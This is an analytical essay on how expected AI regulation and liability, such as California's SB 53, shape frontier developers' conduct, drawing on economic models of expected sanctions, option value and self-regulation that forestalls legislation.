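# How anticipated future regulation shapes AI developer conduct before any harm occurs

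## Regulation that acts through expectation

Companies often change what they do because of laws that do not bind them yet. A manufacturer may redesign a product two years before a new safety standard starts, or drop an ingredient because a ban looks likely, even if the ban never comes. Companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are in this position with much of the law that concerns them, because legislators are still drafting, delaying and fighting over it.

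Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, did not require large AI developers to publish such a document until January 1, 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), no other major AI company had yet set out its plans. The framework explains how Anthropic assesses and limits several dangers, including AI help with cyberattacks or with biological and nuclear weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and loss of human control over them. It also covers how the company protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and how it responds to safety incidents.

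SB 53 probably changed Anthropic's conduct less than the dates suggest. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), Anthropic said that much of the framework grew out of practices it had followed for years. It had run a voluntary policy on extreme risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since 2023, and it already published detailed reports with each new model. SB 53 plausibly added a separate document that met the law's requirements and deadline. The case shows clearly that a firm will act before a rule applies, but it gives little evidence of how far the rule altered the firm's safeguards.

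### What counts as an anticipatory effect

An anticipatory effect is a change in a firm's present conduct caused by its expectation of a future rule, lawsuit or penalty. It is the difference between what the firm does and what it would have done with a different expectation. For example, SB 53's anticipatory effect on Anthropic in late 2025 would be any difference between what the company published, and when, and what it would have published if it had thought the law would never take effect. The change can make the firm more or less careful, and it counts even if legislators later abandon the rule.

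Expectations of regulation vary widely in strength. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, so by December developers knew both its text and its starting date. A bill in committee gives a firm much less information, and a firm can only guess at a rule that nobody has drafted. A credible threat is a prospective rule or penalty that firms believe a government will adopt and enforce.

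Conduct anticipates regulation only if the duty does not yet apply when the firm acts. A large developer that publishes its framework today is complying with a law already in force, even if it is thinking about a future fine.

Reacting to a disaster is also different from anticipating regulation, although the two overlap in practice. In September 2026, California had a new chatbot law, Adam's Law, named after a teenager who took his own life after consulting OpenAI's ChatGPT (Forlini, 2026, *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*). A company that changes its chatbot because of such a death is responding to harm. A competitor with no such death on its record may make the same change because it now expects legislation, which is an anticipatory effect.

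Safety work that a firm would have done anyway, from conviction or because customers want it, is the hardest thing to separate from the effect of expected regulation. Economists met the same problem when they tried to explain why companies cut pollution further than the law required. Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* argues that cost savings and green marketing explain only a modest part of these cuts, and that the chance to influence regulation makes them profitable. That conclusion may not carry over to AI, because some people who run AI companies believe the technology could be catastrophic, and that belief can motivate safety work even when no regulation is expected.

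If firms change their conduct before a law passes, they may have anticipated the law, or something else may have prompted both the firms and the legislators to act. A frightening cyberattack, for example, could lead developers to add safeguards and a state to pass a bill, with neither causing the other. Malani and Reif (2015), in *Interpreting pre-trends as anticipation*, point out that researchers usually explain such early changes by treating the law as a product of circumstances, even though anticipation would fit the same data.

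Studies that ignore anticipation can underestimate a law's effect. Suppose ten surgeons move to a state while it is considering a bill to limit the damages that patients can win from doctors, and ten more move there after the bill passes. A researcher who compares the state just before passage with the state afterwards counts only the second ten, although the law attracted all twenty. In the working-paper version of their study of how US tort reform (laws that restrict injury lawsuits) affected the supply of physicians, Malani and Reif (2010) found that allowing for anticipation doubled the estimated effect.

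Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI developers. The broadest evidence comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Many of those studies indicate that the prospect of regulation leads firms to write internal policies, create specialist jobs and spend money on oversight before any rules can be enforced. But 106 of the 161 relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so most of this evidence is what employees believe about their employers' motives. Deng and colleagues also list the leading AI labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, among the places researchers still need to study. They warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a firm sets up committees and paperwork without changing its products, and a firm can do that before a law as easily as after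 it.

### Two meanings of "preempt"

Writers use "preempt" in two different senses. Economists often use it to describe firms acting to avoid legislation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), for example, models "strategic self-regulation that preempts political action", in which companies restrain themselves so that no law is passed. Lawyers use the word when one government's law displaces another's. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* uses it in this sense when it discusses a national framework that could preempt a "state patchwork" of laws.

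City Journal, a magazine of the Manhattan Institute, quotes the law professor Aram Gavoor in the same argument on companies that govern themselves to stave off intervention and on federal law that overrides conflicting state rules. An AI company might want both, but staving off intervention involves changing its own behaviour, while overriding state rules involves persuading Congress.

Voluntary restraint meant to make legislation less likely or milder is better called "forestalling" than "preemption", because federal preemption is the displacement of US state laws by federal law. A 2019 article from Stanford Graduate School of Business uses "forestalling" this way, for firms that go beyond existing rules to weaken support for stricter ones.

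### Developers, frameworks and liability

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. SB 53 defines the category by computation, which can be measured, and covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic). A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates also took in $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). Only large frontier developers must publish a framework, but smaller ones must still report on their models and protect whistleblowers.

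*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that uses the same computing threshold but different financial ones. The bill's duty to publish a framework applies only to companies that have at least $50 million in revenue and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A growing company therefore has to forecast its own revenue and spending as well as which rules will become law.

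A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what safeguards it will apply. Anthropic has a voluntary one, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and another that it wrote for SB 53. A company can rewrite a voluntary policy whenever it likes, but SB 53 requires large developers to follow the framework they publish. One reason Anthropic gave for supporting the law was that companies could no longer quietly abandon their commitments as models improve or competition grows.

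Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, and courts usually decide it after the harm occurs. In May 2025, for example, a federal court in Florida allowed a product liability claim over a young user's suicide to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, as the law firm Faegre Drinker reported in *California Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and More Developments* (2025). The ruling left open whether the company was at fault. *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for legislators by Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), distinguishes policies that prevent harm from policies that respond to it. Liability formally belongs to the second group, but it can also prevent harm when developers take more care because they expect that a court could hold them liable.

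### Four channels

Expected rules reach a developer's present conduct through four channels, and one company can respond through several of them at once.

One effect of expected regulation is early preparation, which is often cheaper than a rush at the deadline. A week or two after Newsom signed SB 53, Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) advised developers to check whether they met the law's definitions and, if so, to consider starting on a framework and on procedures for reporting serious incidents. Employment agreements might also need revision because of the whistleblower rules. Work like this takes months and involves several departments.

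However, preparing for regulation does not necessarily make AI safer. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) observed that firms were starting to adjust to the European Union's AI Act, which was expected to be in full effect by 2027. They catalogued ways a firm could reduce its obligations by keeping an activity outside the Act's scope, qualifying for an exemption, or staying out of a category that attracts closer scrutiny. They call this "avoision", conduct on the line between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. Some firms may go further and decide not to develop a technology in regions with stricter rules. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of why organisations abandon AI systems, includes this decision as "regulatory flight".

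Forestalling is the second channel. Maxwell and colleagues explain that citizens who want a law must spend money and effort on organising, informing themselves and lobbying. If firms voluntarily give them part of what they want, the remaining gain may no longer justify the effort. Officials can also prompt such concessions. *Ruling by bullying* (Álvarez Ugarte, 2026) describes officials who warn internet companies that new or stricter rules will follow unless they change their behaviour, and who sometimes get what they want without passing any rule. The firm gives up some freedom now to keep the rest, which makes sense only if it finds the threat credible.

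The third channel is fear of later lawsuits. Unlike the others, it does not require a legislature to act, because courts can apply general law on negligence or defective products to a new technology. A developer that releases a model today cannot know which standard of care a judge will apply years later, so it may test more than any statute requires or keep records to show that it was careful.

Through the fourth channel, firms try to act before a rule takes effect or to shape it. A company may release a product early because release will be harder later, in which case the prospect of regulation hastens the conduct that worried the regulator. A company may also lobby. OpenAI has asked California to extend SB 53, a law it once fought, to models that are still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September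 2026 it also asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including independent assessment and evaluations before a model's release, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). Such requests are hard to interpret from outside, because a company may sincerely want the safeguards and may also prefer a strict rule that it already meets to an unknown one that it does not. Anthropic used both this channel and the first when it published early and, in the same announcement, urged Congress to adopt a federal transparency standard along lines it had proposed.

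### When enforcement comes late

All four channels depend on future events, which in AI may happen in an awkward order. Enforcement lag is the time between a developer's decision and when a court or regulator could impose a penalty for it. If a developer skips a safety test in early 2027, the model causes harm in 2028, and the earliest a court could order payment is 2031, the lag is about four years.

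Legislatures can lengthen the delay before regulation takes effect. Colorado enacted an AI law in May 2024 that requires developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against discrimination, but Curl and Rozenshtein noted in March 2026 that its provisions would not take effect until June 2026 at the earliest. If no law exists yet, the time needed to pass one adds to the delay. City Journal counts fifty years from the Wright brothers to the creation of the Federal Aviation Administration. This overstates the gap, since federal licensing of pilots began in the 1920s, but even two decades is a long time in AI.

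The contrast is sharpest for people who expect a takeoff, a period in which AI capability rises very fast, usually because AI does much of the research that improves AI. The idea has entered mainstream policy writing. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, says California will need to respond to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research and sets off an "intelligence explosion". A California State Assembly analysis quotes a related warning that if capabilities leap suddenly, mitigation might be impossible for a government that waited for stronger evidence.

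The expectation of a rule may not restrain a developer that expects AI progress to outrun enforcement. The prospect of a fine in 2031 affects a decision in 2027 only if the company thinks that someone will be able to collect it and that the money will still matter. An executive who expects AI to transform the economy by 2029, or expects the company to be beyond any government's reach by then, has reason to doubt both. This is true even if the forecast is wrong, because the company acts on what its leaders believe.

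The doubt applies more to distant legal threats than to imminent ones. Anthropic was preparing for a duty that would take effect in thirteen days, and hardly any view about takeoff would have made that duty seem irrelevant. A lawsuit over a model that has yet to cause harm is years away, so the developer's forecast of AI progress could determine whether the threat affects its conduct at all.

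## How a developer weighs a rule that does not yet exist

A company can estimate how much a possible future penalty should matter to it today. Suppose a frontier developer is deciding whether to hire an outside team to test its models for help with cyberattacks. No law requires this precaution, but a legislature is considering a bill that would. The estimate needs six quantities:

- C is the cost of the precaution.
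- p is the chance that the legislature enacts the rule.
- q is the chance that a regulator or court then enforces it against this company.
- S is the sanction, in dollars.
- r is the discount rate, the yearly return the company could earn on its money elsewhere.
- T is the number of years until the sanction falls.

The precaution pays if

C < p × q × S ÷ (1 + r)^T

In an invented example, the precaution costs $20 million and the sanction is $200 million. The developer gives the bill a 50% chance of passing and thinks a regulator would then have a 40% chance of penalising it, so the overall chance of a sanction is 20% and the expected sanction is $40 million. The developer would not have to pay for three years, though, and at a discount rate of 10% a dollar due then is worth about 75 cents now. The expected sanction is therefore about $30 million in today's money, which is more than the precaution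 costs, so the precaution is financially worthwhile.

The result is fairly sensitive to the inputs. The precaution is no longer worth its cost if the bill's chance of passing drops below one in three, so news of a likely veto could lead the company to cancel it. The same is true if the sanction is more than about seven years away. The example also assumes that the precaution removes the whole risk. If the outside testers only halved the chance of a sanction, they would be worth $15 million to the company, and it would not hire them. Finally, the formula assumes 100% sanction survival (the probability that a penalty can still be imposed, and still matters to the firm, when it falls due), which a developer that expects a takeoff may doubt.

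### Certainty and severity

Because the formula multiplies p, q and S, doubling the chance of enforcement has the same effect as doubling the fine. Either change would raise the expected sanction in the example to about $60 million.

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay first published in 1968, treats an offender as someone who compares the expected benefit of an offence with that of other uses of their time. Whether a higher chance of conviction deters more than an equal percentage increase in the punishment then depends on the offender's attitude to risk. Certainty matters more to people who like risk, severity matters more to people who dislike it, and the two matter equally to people who are neutral. People with experience of the courts commonly believed that certainty deters more, which in Becker's framework implies that offenders like risk.

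Companies may be different. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, an analysis of how the prospect of legal change affects private decisions, argues that large entities with many owners are roughly risk neutral, because each owner bears only a small part of any loss. The formula therefore suits a large listed company better than a start-up whose founders have most of their wealth in it. The founders would probably fear a 2% chance of a $2 billion fine more than a 20% chance of a $200 million one, although the expected fine is the same. (If the start-up is worth only $500 million, of course, most of the $2 billion is an empty threat.)

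Becker found that the cheapest policy for legislators to adopt against risk-neutral offenders would be to set enormous fines and spend less on inspectors, since catching and convicting people costs money. But he also noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is severe. If regulators behave similarly, a bill that doubles S may reduce q, and a developer that looks only at the maximum fine will overestimate the threat.

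### How later statutes reach today's decisions

Most statutes penalise only conduct after their enactment, whereas the calculation so far treats the sanction as a penalty for what the developer does today. US courts presume that a new statute does not penalise earlier conduct unless Congress clearly intended it to. Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, quotes the Supreme Court's reasoning that people should have an opportunity to know the law and conform to it. So a developer that skips a test in 2027 will usually owe nothing under a testing law that passes in 2028. Lawsuits are the main exception, because a court can award damages for conduct long before the suit.

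A future statute matters to a company today mainly because the company would have to adjust to it. Kaplow gives the example of an investment that pays off evenly over thirty years. If the government changes the tax rules after the first year, the investor faces the new rules for twenty-nine years even if the change applies only to later years, so a careful investor considers that possibility before investing.

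A developer may replace a frontier model within a year, in which case a rule three years away will never apply to it. The developer's security systems, testing software and trained staff last longer, so expected rules mostly affect these.

Shavell distinguishes precautions that last from those a firm must pay for again each period. A smoke scrubber, mechanics' knowledge of a safer way to overhaul an engine, and procedures for collecting and reporting data all remain useful after the firm first pays for them. Inspecting a tank for leaks three times a week is a recurring precaution, because this year's inspections do not make next year's any cheaper. In an AI company, software that records dangerous requests is a lasting precaution, while the hours staff spend reading those records are a recurring one. An expected law gives the company a reason to build the software early, but much less reason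 to start reading the records early, since the company can begin that when the law takes effect.

Kaplow points out a gap in the incentives that later rules create. Suppose a product is already harming people, but the government does not know it yet. A manufacturer that expects a purely prospective rule has reason to consider only the harm that will occur after the government discovers the problem and acts. If a developer will retire an AI model before then, the expected rule gives the developer no reason to consider any of the model's harm.

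Exemptions can weaken the incentive further. Legislators often "grandfather" existing equipment, or exempt it from a new rule. Kaplow argues that firms that expect such relief will invest too much in things that later turn out to be harmful. Shavell replies that this holds when firms must pay for all the harm they cause, but not when the law sets a standard of care. Under a standard, it can make sense to exempt a firm that already has a decent scrubber, because a new one would cost its full price and reduce pollution only slightly more. Both arguments are about what governments should do. For a developer forecasting regulation, an exemption means that p is lower for the systems it already has.

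### The value of waiting

The formula compares acting now with never acting. But if the rule will apply only to later conduct, the developer can also wait and take the precaution only if the bill passes.

In the running example, acting now costs $20 million and never acting costs about $30 million in expected sanctions. Suppose the developer waits three years and the precaution still costs $20 million. There is a 50% chance that it will have to spend that money, so after discounting, the expected cost of waiting is about $7.5 million in today's terms, far less than either alternative. Acting now becomes the better choice only if the late precaution would cost more than about $53 million, for instance because the company would have to retrain a model or redesign a data centre. The case for acting early therefore depends heavily on how much more the precaution would cost later.

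Economists call the advantage of keeping a decision open "option value". Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, illustrates it with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At a 10% discount rate, building the factory now yields an expected profit of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises yields an expected $386 in today's money, even though the firm gives up a year's sales. Pindyck stresses that waiting has this value because the firm cannot recover its spending and is able to delay it.

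*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), by the economists McDonald and Siegel, found that under reasonable assumptions a firm may do best to wait until an investment's benefits are twice its costs. Waiting loses its value when the chance to act is about to disappear, as happens with each new model if a developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data only before training starts.

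*Policy Uncertainty and Private Investment in Developing Countries* (Rodrik, 1989) applies the same reasoning to doubts about whether a policy will last. An entrepreneur who moves money into an industry because of a government reform loses the costs of moving if the government reverses it. When the costs of entering and leaving total 75% of the capital, a 10% yearly chance of reversal discourages investment as much as a tax of 7.5 percentage points on the annual return, and a 20% chance as much as a tax of 15 points. Rodrik assumes that entrepreneurs are risk neutral, so the effect does not depend on risk aversion.

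Rodrik also found that such doubts can be self-fulfilling, because a reform that attracts no investment is less likely to survive. Something similar could happen to an AI law if developers expect its repeal and do not prepare to comply, since few would then have a stake in keeping it.

Coal-fired power stations in the United States provide a good test of the theory. In 2005 the Environmental Protection Agency announced the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which would tighten limits on sulphur dioxide in eastern states from 2010. Florida, Minnesota and Texas argued in court that the rule should not cover them, and power stations there did not learn until December 2008 whether it would. Dorsey (2017), in *Waiting on the Courts*, compared power stations in these three states with those in states where the rule was more certain to apply.

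Power plants with more doubt that the rule would survive in court installed fewer scrubbers, which are expensive and hard to reverse. They relied more on buying emissions permits or switching to cleaner coal, which they could stop at any time. The published paper, *Waiting for the Courts* (2019), reports that these plants reduced pollution by 13% less on average, and that the uncertainty added $124 million to the cost of compliance by delaying efficient investments. Many of them installed scrubbers or similar equipment after the court upheld the rule.

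The study does not fully separate the value of waiting from a lower p, because the lawsuit both created doubt and made the rule less likely to apply in those three states. Other lawsuits also threatened the whole rule, though Dorsey argues these probably affected all the power stations equally. Dorsey found similar results when comparing only companies that owned power stations in both groups of states, which makes it less likely that the results were due to more reluctant owners in the three states.

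In the same episode, power stations under the rule cut their sulphur dioxide emissions by more than half in the five years before it started, which shows how strong an anticipatory effect can be. But they had an unusual reason to hurry. A permit issued before 2010 would still cover a full ton of emissions under the new rule, while later permits would cover only half a ton, so a company that cut early could save its spare permits to use or sell later. AI developers have no comparable reward for early safety work.

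Removing uncertainty about a rule does not always improve conduct. In *Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity*, Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang (2022) studied a US rule on mercury and other toxic emissions. They estimated that deciding early whether the rule would stand would have raised coal generators' profits by $1.39 billion and the cost of pollution by $0.65 billion to $1.78 billion. The increase in pollution depended on generators having the option to close plants. If closures had been unlikely, early certainty would have reduced pollution.

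### Penalties and standards in an AI supply chain

A developer usually chooses how much safety work to do, not just whether to do it, and its customers may do some of the work themselves. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a mathematical model of these choices. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The chatbot cuts the agencies' costs, but it sometimes has accidents, such as giving customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies bear the resulting fines and reputational damage. The provider first decides how much safety training data to collect. It then bargains with each agency over the fee, and the agencies decide how much data of their own to add before they compete for customers.

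Each agency's cost per unit of output is a + b ÷ N^β. N is the effective amount of safety data behind its chatbot, b is the cost that more data can reduce, and a is the cost that would remain even with perfect training. The exponent β measures how quickly accidents become rarer as data grows.

Higher fines for accidents increase b, which raises safety investment, but less than proportionally. An agency that collects its own data stops when the next piece would cost more than it saves, and the amount it collects is proportional to b^(1/(1+β)). If β is 1, for example, doubling b increases the data behind the chatbot by about 41%.

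A minimum standard for the finished chatbots has no effect if the agencies already exceed it. A higher standard raises total safety investment and never leads the provider to invest less. A minimum standard for the provider's own model can lead the agencies to cut back their own safety work, but not by enough to reduce the total. Very strict standards lower profits and may cause agencies to drop the model or the provider to leave the market. Tsoy notes that in an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, weak regulation could reduce safety investment. That model had only one downstream firm and different assumptions about the costs of safety, so the effect of a weak rule seems to depend on details that nobody has yet measured.

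New liability for accidents gives the provider more reason to prevent them but also reduces the profits available to pay for prevention. Safety investment rises if extra data can prevent most of the new costs, and may fall otherwise. If the law only shifts existing liability from the agencies to the provider, safety investment does not change, because the provider recovers the money through higher fees.

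Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement of rules that already exist, so p and q are both 1 and there is no delay. With the odds and timing of the running example, a bill's $200 million sanction is worth about $30 million today, so the bill would have about 15% of the force Tsoy assumes. Tsoy also treats the downstream firms as identical and leaves out catastrophic risks, so the results are more informative about fines for a misleading chatbot than about the cyberattacks and biological weapons that developers' safety frameworks address.

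### Reputation, staff and beliefs

The agencies in Tsoy's model would invest in safety even without a regulator, because accidents damage their reputations. The expected-sanction formula leaves out reputational damage and any effect on staff. Researchers who worry about AI risk may prefer to work for a company that takes precautions, and replacing those who leave is expensive. In the running example, acting now costs about $12.5 million more than waiting, so the developer should act now if three years of better reputation and easier hiring are worth more than that.

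Hiring staff also makes preparations harder to undo. Pindyck notes that spending on new workers is partly irreversible because hiring, training and firing them is costly. This gives a company reason to hesitate before recruiting a compliance team for a bill that may fail, but it may also lead a company that already has a team to keep it after the bill fails.

The formula also requires values for p and q, and managers act on the values they believe. *Deterrence*, an article about criminal punishment, proposes treating deterrence as a way of transmitting information as well as a system of sanctions, because people respond to the risk they perceive. It also notes that very little data existed on how perceived risk relates to actual risk.

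Researchers can sometimes infer what companies expect from what they do. Gowrisankaran and colleagues looked for the expectations that would explain the coal generators' decisions to install equipment or close. They estimated that the generators' perceived chance of enforcement fell as low as 43%, even though the government had already adopted the rule. Nobody has made such an estimate for AI developers, whose managers may disagree widely about the same bill. In the running example, if waiting is impossible, an executive who gives the bill a 60% chance of passing will buy the precaution, but one who gives it a 30% chance will not.

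## Self-regulation meant to forestall legislation

Firms can lower the chance of a law by regulating themselves first, whereas in the expected-sanction formula a developer can only forecast that chance. Maxwell and colleagues worked out when self-regulation is profitable, using pollution as their example.

### A game in three stages

The players are a group of identical firms and a larger group of identical consumers, who buy the firms' product but dislike the pollution from making it.

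In the first stage, the firms decide how much, if at all, to cut pollution voluntarily. In the second, the consumers see the cut and decide whether to lobby for a law, which requires paying a fixed cost to organise. If they do, both sides spend money on lobbying, and the outcome determines how much further the government makes the firms cut. If they don't, there is no law. In the third stage, the firms compete to sell their product, and the more they have cut pollution, the higher their costs are.

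Everyone looks ahead, so the way to solve the game is to start from the end. The consumers stay out of politics if

U(V) ≥ U(V + R) − m − f

V is the voluntary cut and R is the further cut consumers would win by lobbying. U is how well off a consumer is with a given total cut, counting both cleaner air and higher prices. Each consumer would spend m on lobbying and f on organising. Staying out of politics saves them m and f, so consumers will settle for a smaller cut than they could win by lobbying, and the firms can take advantage of this.

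Companies usually try to keep competitors out of their market by making entry less profitable, whereas the firms here keep consumers out of politics by making them better off. A larger voluntary cut helps all consumers, but it helps those who don't campaign more than those who do.

Firms can forestall legislation through voluntary cuts only when consumers' organising costs are in a middle range. If these costs are very high, consumers would not campaign even if the firms did nothing, so the firms do nothing. At lower costs, consumers might campaign, so the firms make a voluntary cut, which has to be larger the cheaper the campaign is. If organising is cheap enough, the cut that would satisfy consumers costs the firms more than fighting a law and living with the result, so voluntary cuts drop suddenly from their highest level to zero.

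That sudden drop does not always happen. Consumers have to pay for lobbying as well as organising, so if lobbying would be expensive enough, firms can profitably forestall political action even by consumers who can organise for free.

### A numerical example

*Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) uses a simpler version that replaces the lobbying contest with a fixed chance that a law passes once somebody campaigns for it. To illustrate the model with invented figures, suppose that each percentage-point cut in pollution is worth $4 million to an environmental group's members. The industry's cost rises with the square of the cut, so a 10% cut costs $4 million, a 20% cut $16 million and a 50% cut $100 million. A proposed law would require a 50% cut. It has a 50% chance of passing if the group campaigns for it and no chance otherwise.

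If the industry does nothing, a campaign has an expected benefit of $100 million, half of the $200 million the law would be worth. The industry's expected cost from the law is $50 million, so it will spend at most that much on forestalling the law.

| Cost of the campaign | Voluntary cut needed to forestall it | Cost of that cut | What the industry does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 40% | $64 million | Makes no cut and risks the law |
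| $40 million | 30% | $36 million | Cuts by 30% |
| $60 million | 20% | $16 million | Cuts by 20% |
| $110 million | None | Nothing | Makes no cut, and nobody campaigns |

Forestalling pays if the campaign would cost between about $29 million and $100 million. Suppose it would cost $60 million. Once the industry has cut pollution by 20%, the law would add only $120 million of benefit. Half of that just equals the cost of the campaign, so the group doesn't campaign.

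The industry spends $16 million and avoids an expected cost of $50 million. The group also gains, because it gets a cut worth $80 million for free, whereas campaigning against an industry that had done nothing would have netted it $40 million on average.

Maxwell and colleagues proved that both sides also gain in their full model, provided that one side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other's works. Consumers who campaign do better if the firms have already made a cut, because they get a larger total cut and spend less on lobbying. So if consumers choose not to campaign even on these better terms, they must prefer the voluntary cut to what they could have won from firms that had done nothing.

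This comparison assumes that legislation would require an expensive campaign. In the example, a 50% cut without any campaign would be worth $100 million after subtracting the industry's costs, while the 20% voluntary cut is worth $64 million. Maxwell and colleagues also found that lobbying produces weaker rules than would be best for society, partly because there are many consumers and each leaves the spending to others. Self-regulation can be even further from what would be best.

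Governments can make campaigns cheaper by funding consumer advocates or making companies publish data about their pollution. If campaigning was previously hopeless, this help can prompt firms to restrain themselves, but it can also backfire. If it lowers the cost of the campaign in the example from $40 million to $20 million, the industry abandons its 30% cut. The group then has an expected gain of $80 million from campaigning, instead of the certain $120 million it would have had without the help.

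### When a likelier law means less restraint

In the expected-sanction formula, a higher chance of legislation always strengthens the case for a precaution. This is not true of forestalling. Suppose the campaign costs $20 million and the law's chance of passing varies:

- Below 10%, nobody campaigns and the industry does nothing.
- From 10% to about 17%, a small cut is enough to keep the group out. At 15%, for instance, the industry cuts pollution by about a sixth.
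- From about 17% to 75%, forestalling costs more than the law is expected to, so the industry does nothing.
- Above 75%, the industry will probably have to pay for a large cut anyway, and a slightly smaller voluntary one is cheaper. At 90%, it cuts by 44%.

Lyon and Maxwell suggest that voluntary action on an issue may come in two bursts, one when a law is still unlikely and another when it is close to passing, with a quiet period between them.

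Firms may also be unsure how much a campaign would cost their opponents, which can lead them to restrain themselves either more or less. In one of Lyon and Maxwell's simulations, an industry that knew the cost made a 32% cut, but one that thought a low, medium or high cost about equally likely made a 37% cut, enough to deter even the cheapest campaign. In another, where campaigns were cheaper on average, the same uncertainty reduced the cut from 45% to 39%, because the industry gambled that its opponents' costs were high. Lyon and Maxwell thought uncertainty might help explain why some American companies were reducing greenhouse gas emissions in 2004, when the Bush administration rejected mandatory limits.

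### Bargaining with a regulator

In these models, the firms make an offer and the public accepts or rejects it. In practice, a regulator often negotiates with an industry and threatens legislation if the talks fail. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) gives the example of the European Commission, which secured promises from European, Japanese and Korean carmakers to reduce new cars' carbon dioxide emissions.

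Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, found that a regulator and a single firm can always reach an agreement that both prefer to waiting for the legislature, and that the agreement is generally stricter when a law is more likely. In the earlier example, with a 50% chance of a law, the industry would accept any guaranteed cut of up to about 35%, since that costs it no more than the $50 million it expects to lose otherwise. A regulator who weighs the public's benefits against the industry's costs would accept anything above about 15%. If the chance of a law rises to 80%, the range rises to between 28% and 45%. Where they settle within the range depends on who bargains better.

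A firm can weaken the regulator's position by restraining itself before the two negotiate. Fleckinger and Glachant model this early restraint and also let the regulator work to make a law more likely, whereas Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, treated that likelihood as fixed. Early restraint makes a law less likely because the regulator has less reason to gather evidence and commit staff time to persuading legislators when the firm has already solved part of the problem.

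Whether early restraint harms the public depends on what the regulator can do. If the regulator can only seek legislation, the public gains, because the regulator can still push for the law as hard as before and the outcome is better if the law fails. If the regulator negotiates with the firm, the public loses. The firm expects the talks, so it restrains itself early only if that will lead to a weaker agreement. This is worthwhile only against a tough negotiator, since a weak one would give the firm a good deal anyway. Fleckinger and Glachant conclude that society would be better off if a weak regulator could not negotiate at all. These results depend on the regulator being able to affect the law's chances of passing. If it can affect only how strict the law is, early restraint makes no difference to social welfare.

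Most voluntary agreements have no legal force, so if a firm breaks one, the regulator can only go back to the legislature. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) studies the consequences. Suppose a law would cost a firm $50 million, including lobbying, but would take three years to arrive. At a 10% discount rate, that is equivalent to about $37.5 million today. The firm will keep an agreement that costs $30 million and break one that costs $45 million, but it will sign either, because even a broken agreement delays the law. A regulator who does not know the firm's discount rate cannot tell whether the firm intends to keep the agreement.

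Glachant found that a voluntary agreement would always be better for society than a law weakened by lobbyists if firms always kept their word, but may be worse if firms can break the agreement. Lobbying makes legislation a poor alternative to an agreement, but it also makes legislation a poor threat for enforcing one. Hansen (1997) also found that some voluntary agreements could both raise firms' costs and reduce social welfare.

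Self-regulation can delay public rules even if nobody breaks a promise. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models a contest over time between firms, activists who can organise boycotts, and sometimes a regulator. In the model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delay. A regulator who wants to avoid the expense of making a rule has a reason to wait and see whether the firm acts first.

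In their model, firms that face no active regulator restrain themselves to prevent or end boycotts, which helps activists and hurts firms. When there is an active regulator, firms restrain themselves to forestall public rules, and this helps firms and hurts activists. The harm from delaying regulation probably varies a lot between industries. A two-year wait for a rule on food packaging may do little harm, but a frontier developer could release several generations of models in that time.

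### Do voluntary measures reduce support for laws?

Self-regulation can forestall legislation only if it makes people less keen on legislation. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested this in experiments on how voters, activists and government officials responded to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) reports that the experiments covered six environmental issues, including a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink.

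Relatively modest self-regulation programmes discouraged voters, activists and officials from seeking much stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. The effect on activists and officials is notable because they probably know more about the issues than voters do and have more influence over whether a bill moves forward.

The experiments support the idea that self-regulation forestalls legislation, but they cast some doubt on whether both sides gain from it. In the numerical example, the environmental group accepts a 20% cut because it has correctly calculated that the rest is not worth a campaign. People who overestimate what a voluntary programme achieves might give up in return for 5%, and could easily be worse off than if they had campaigned. But losing interest in a law is not always a mistake, since someone may reasonably decide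 that a modest improvement has made a burdensome law unnecessary.

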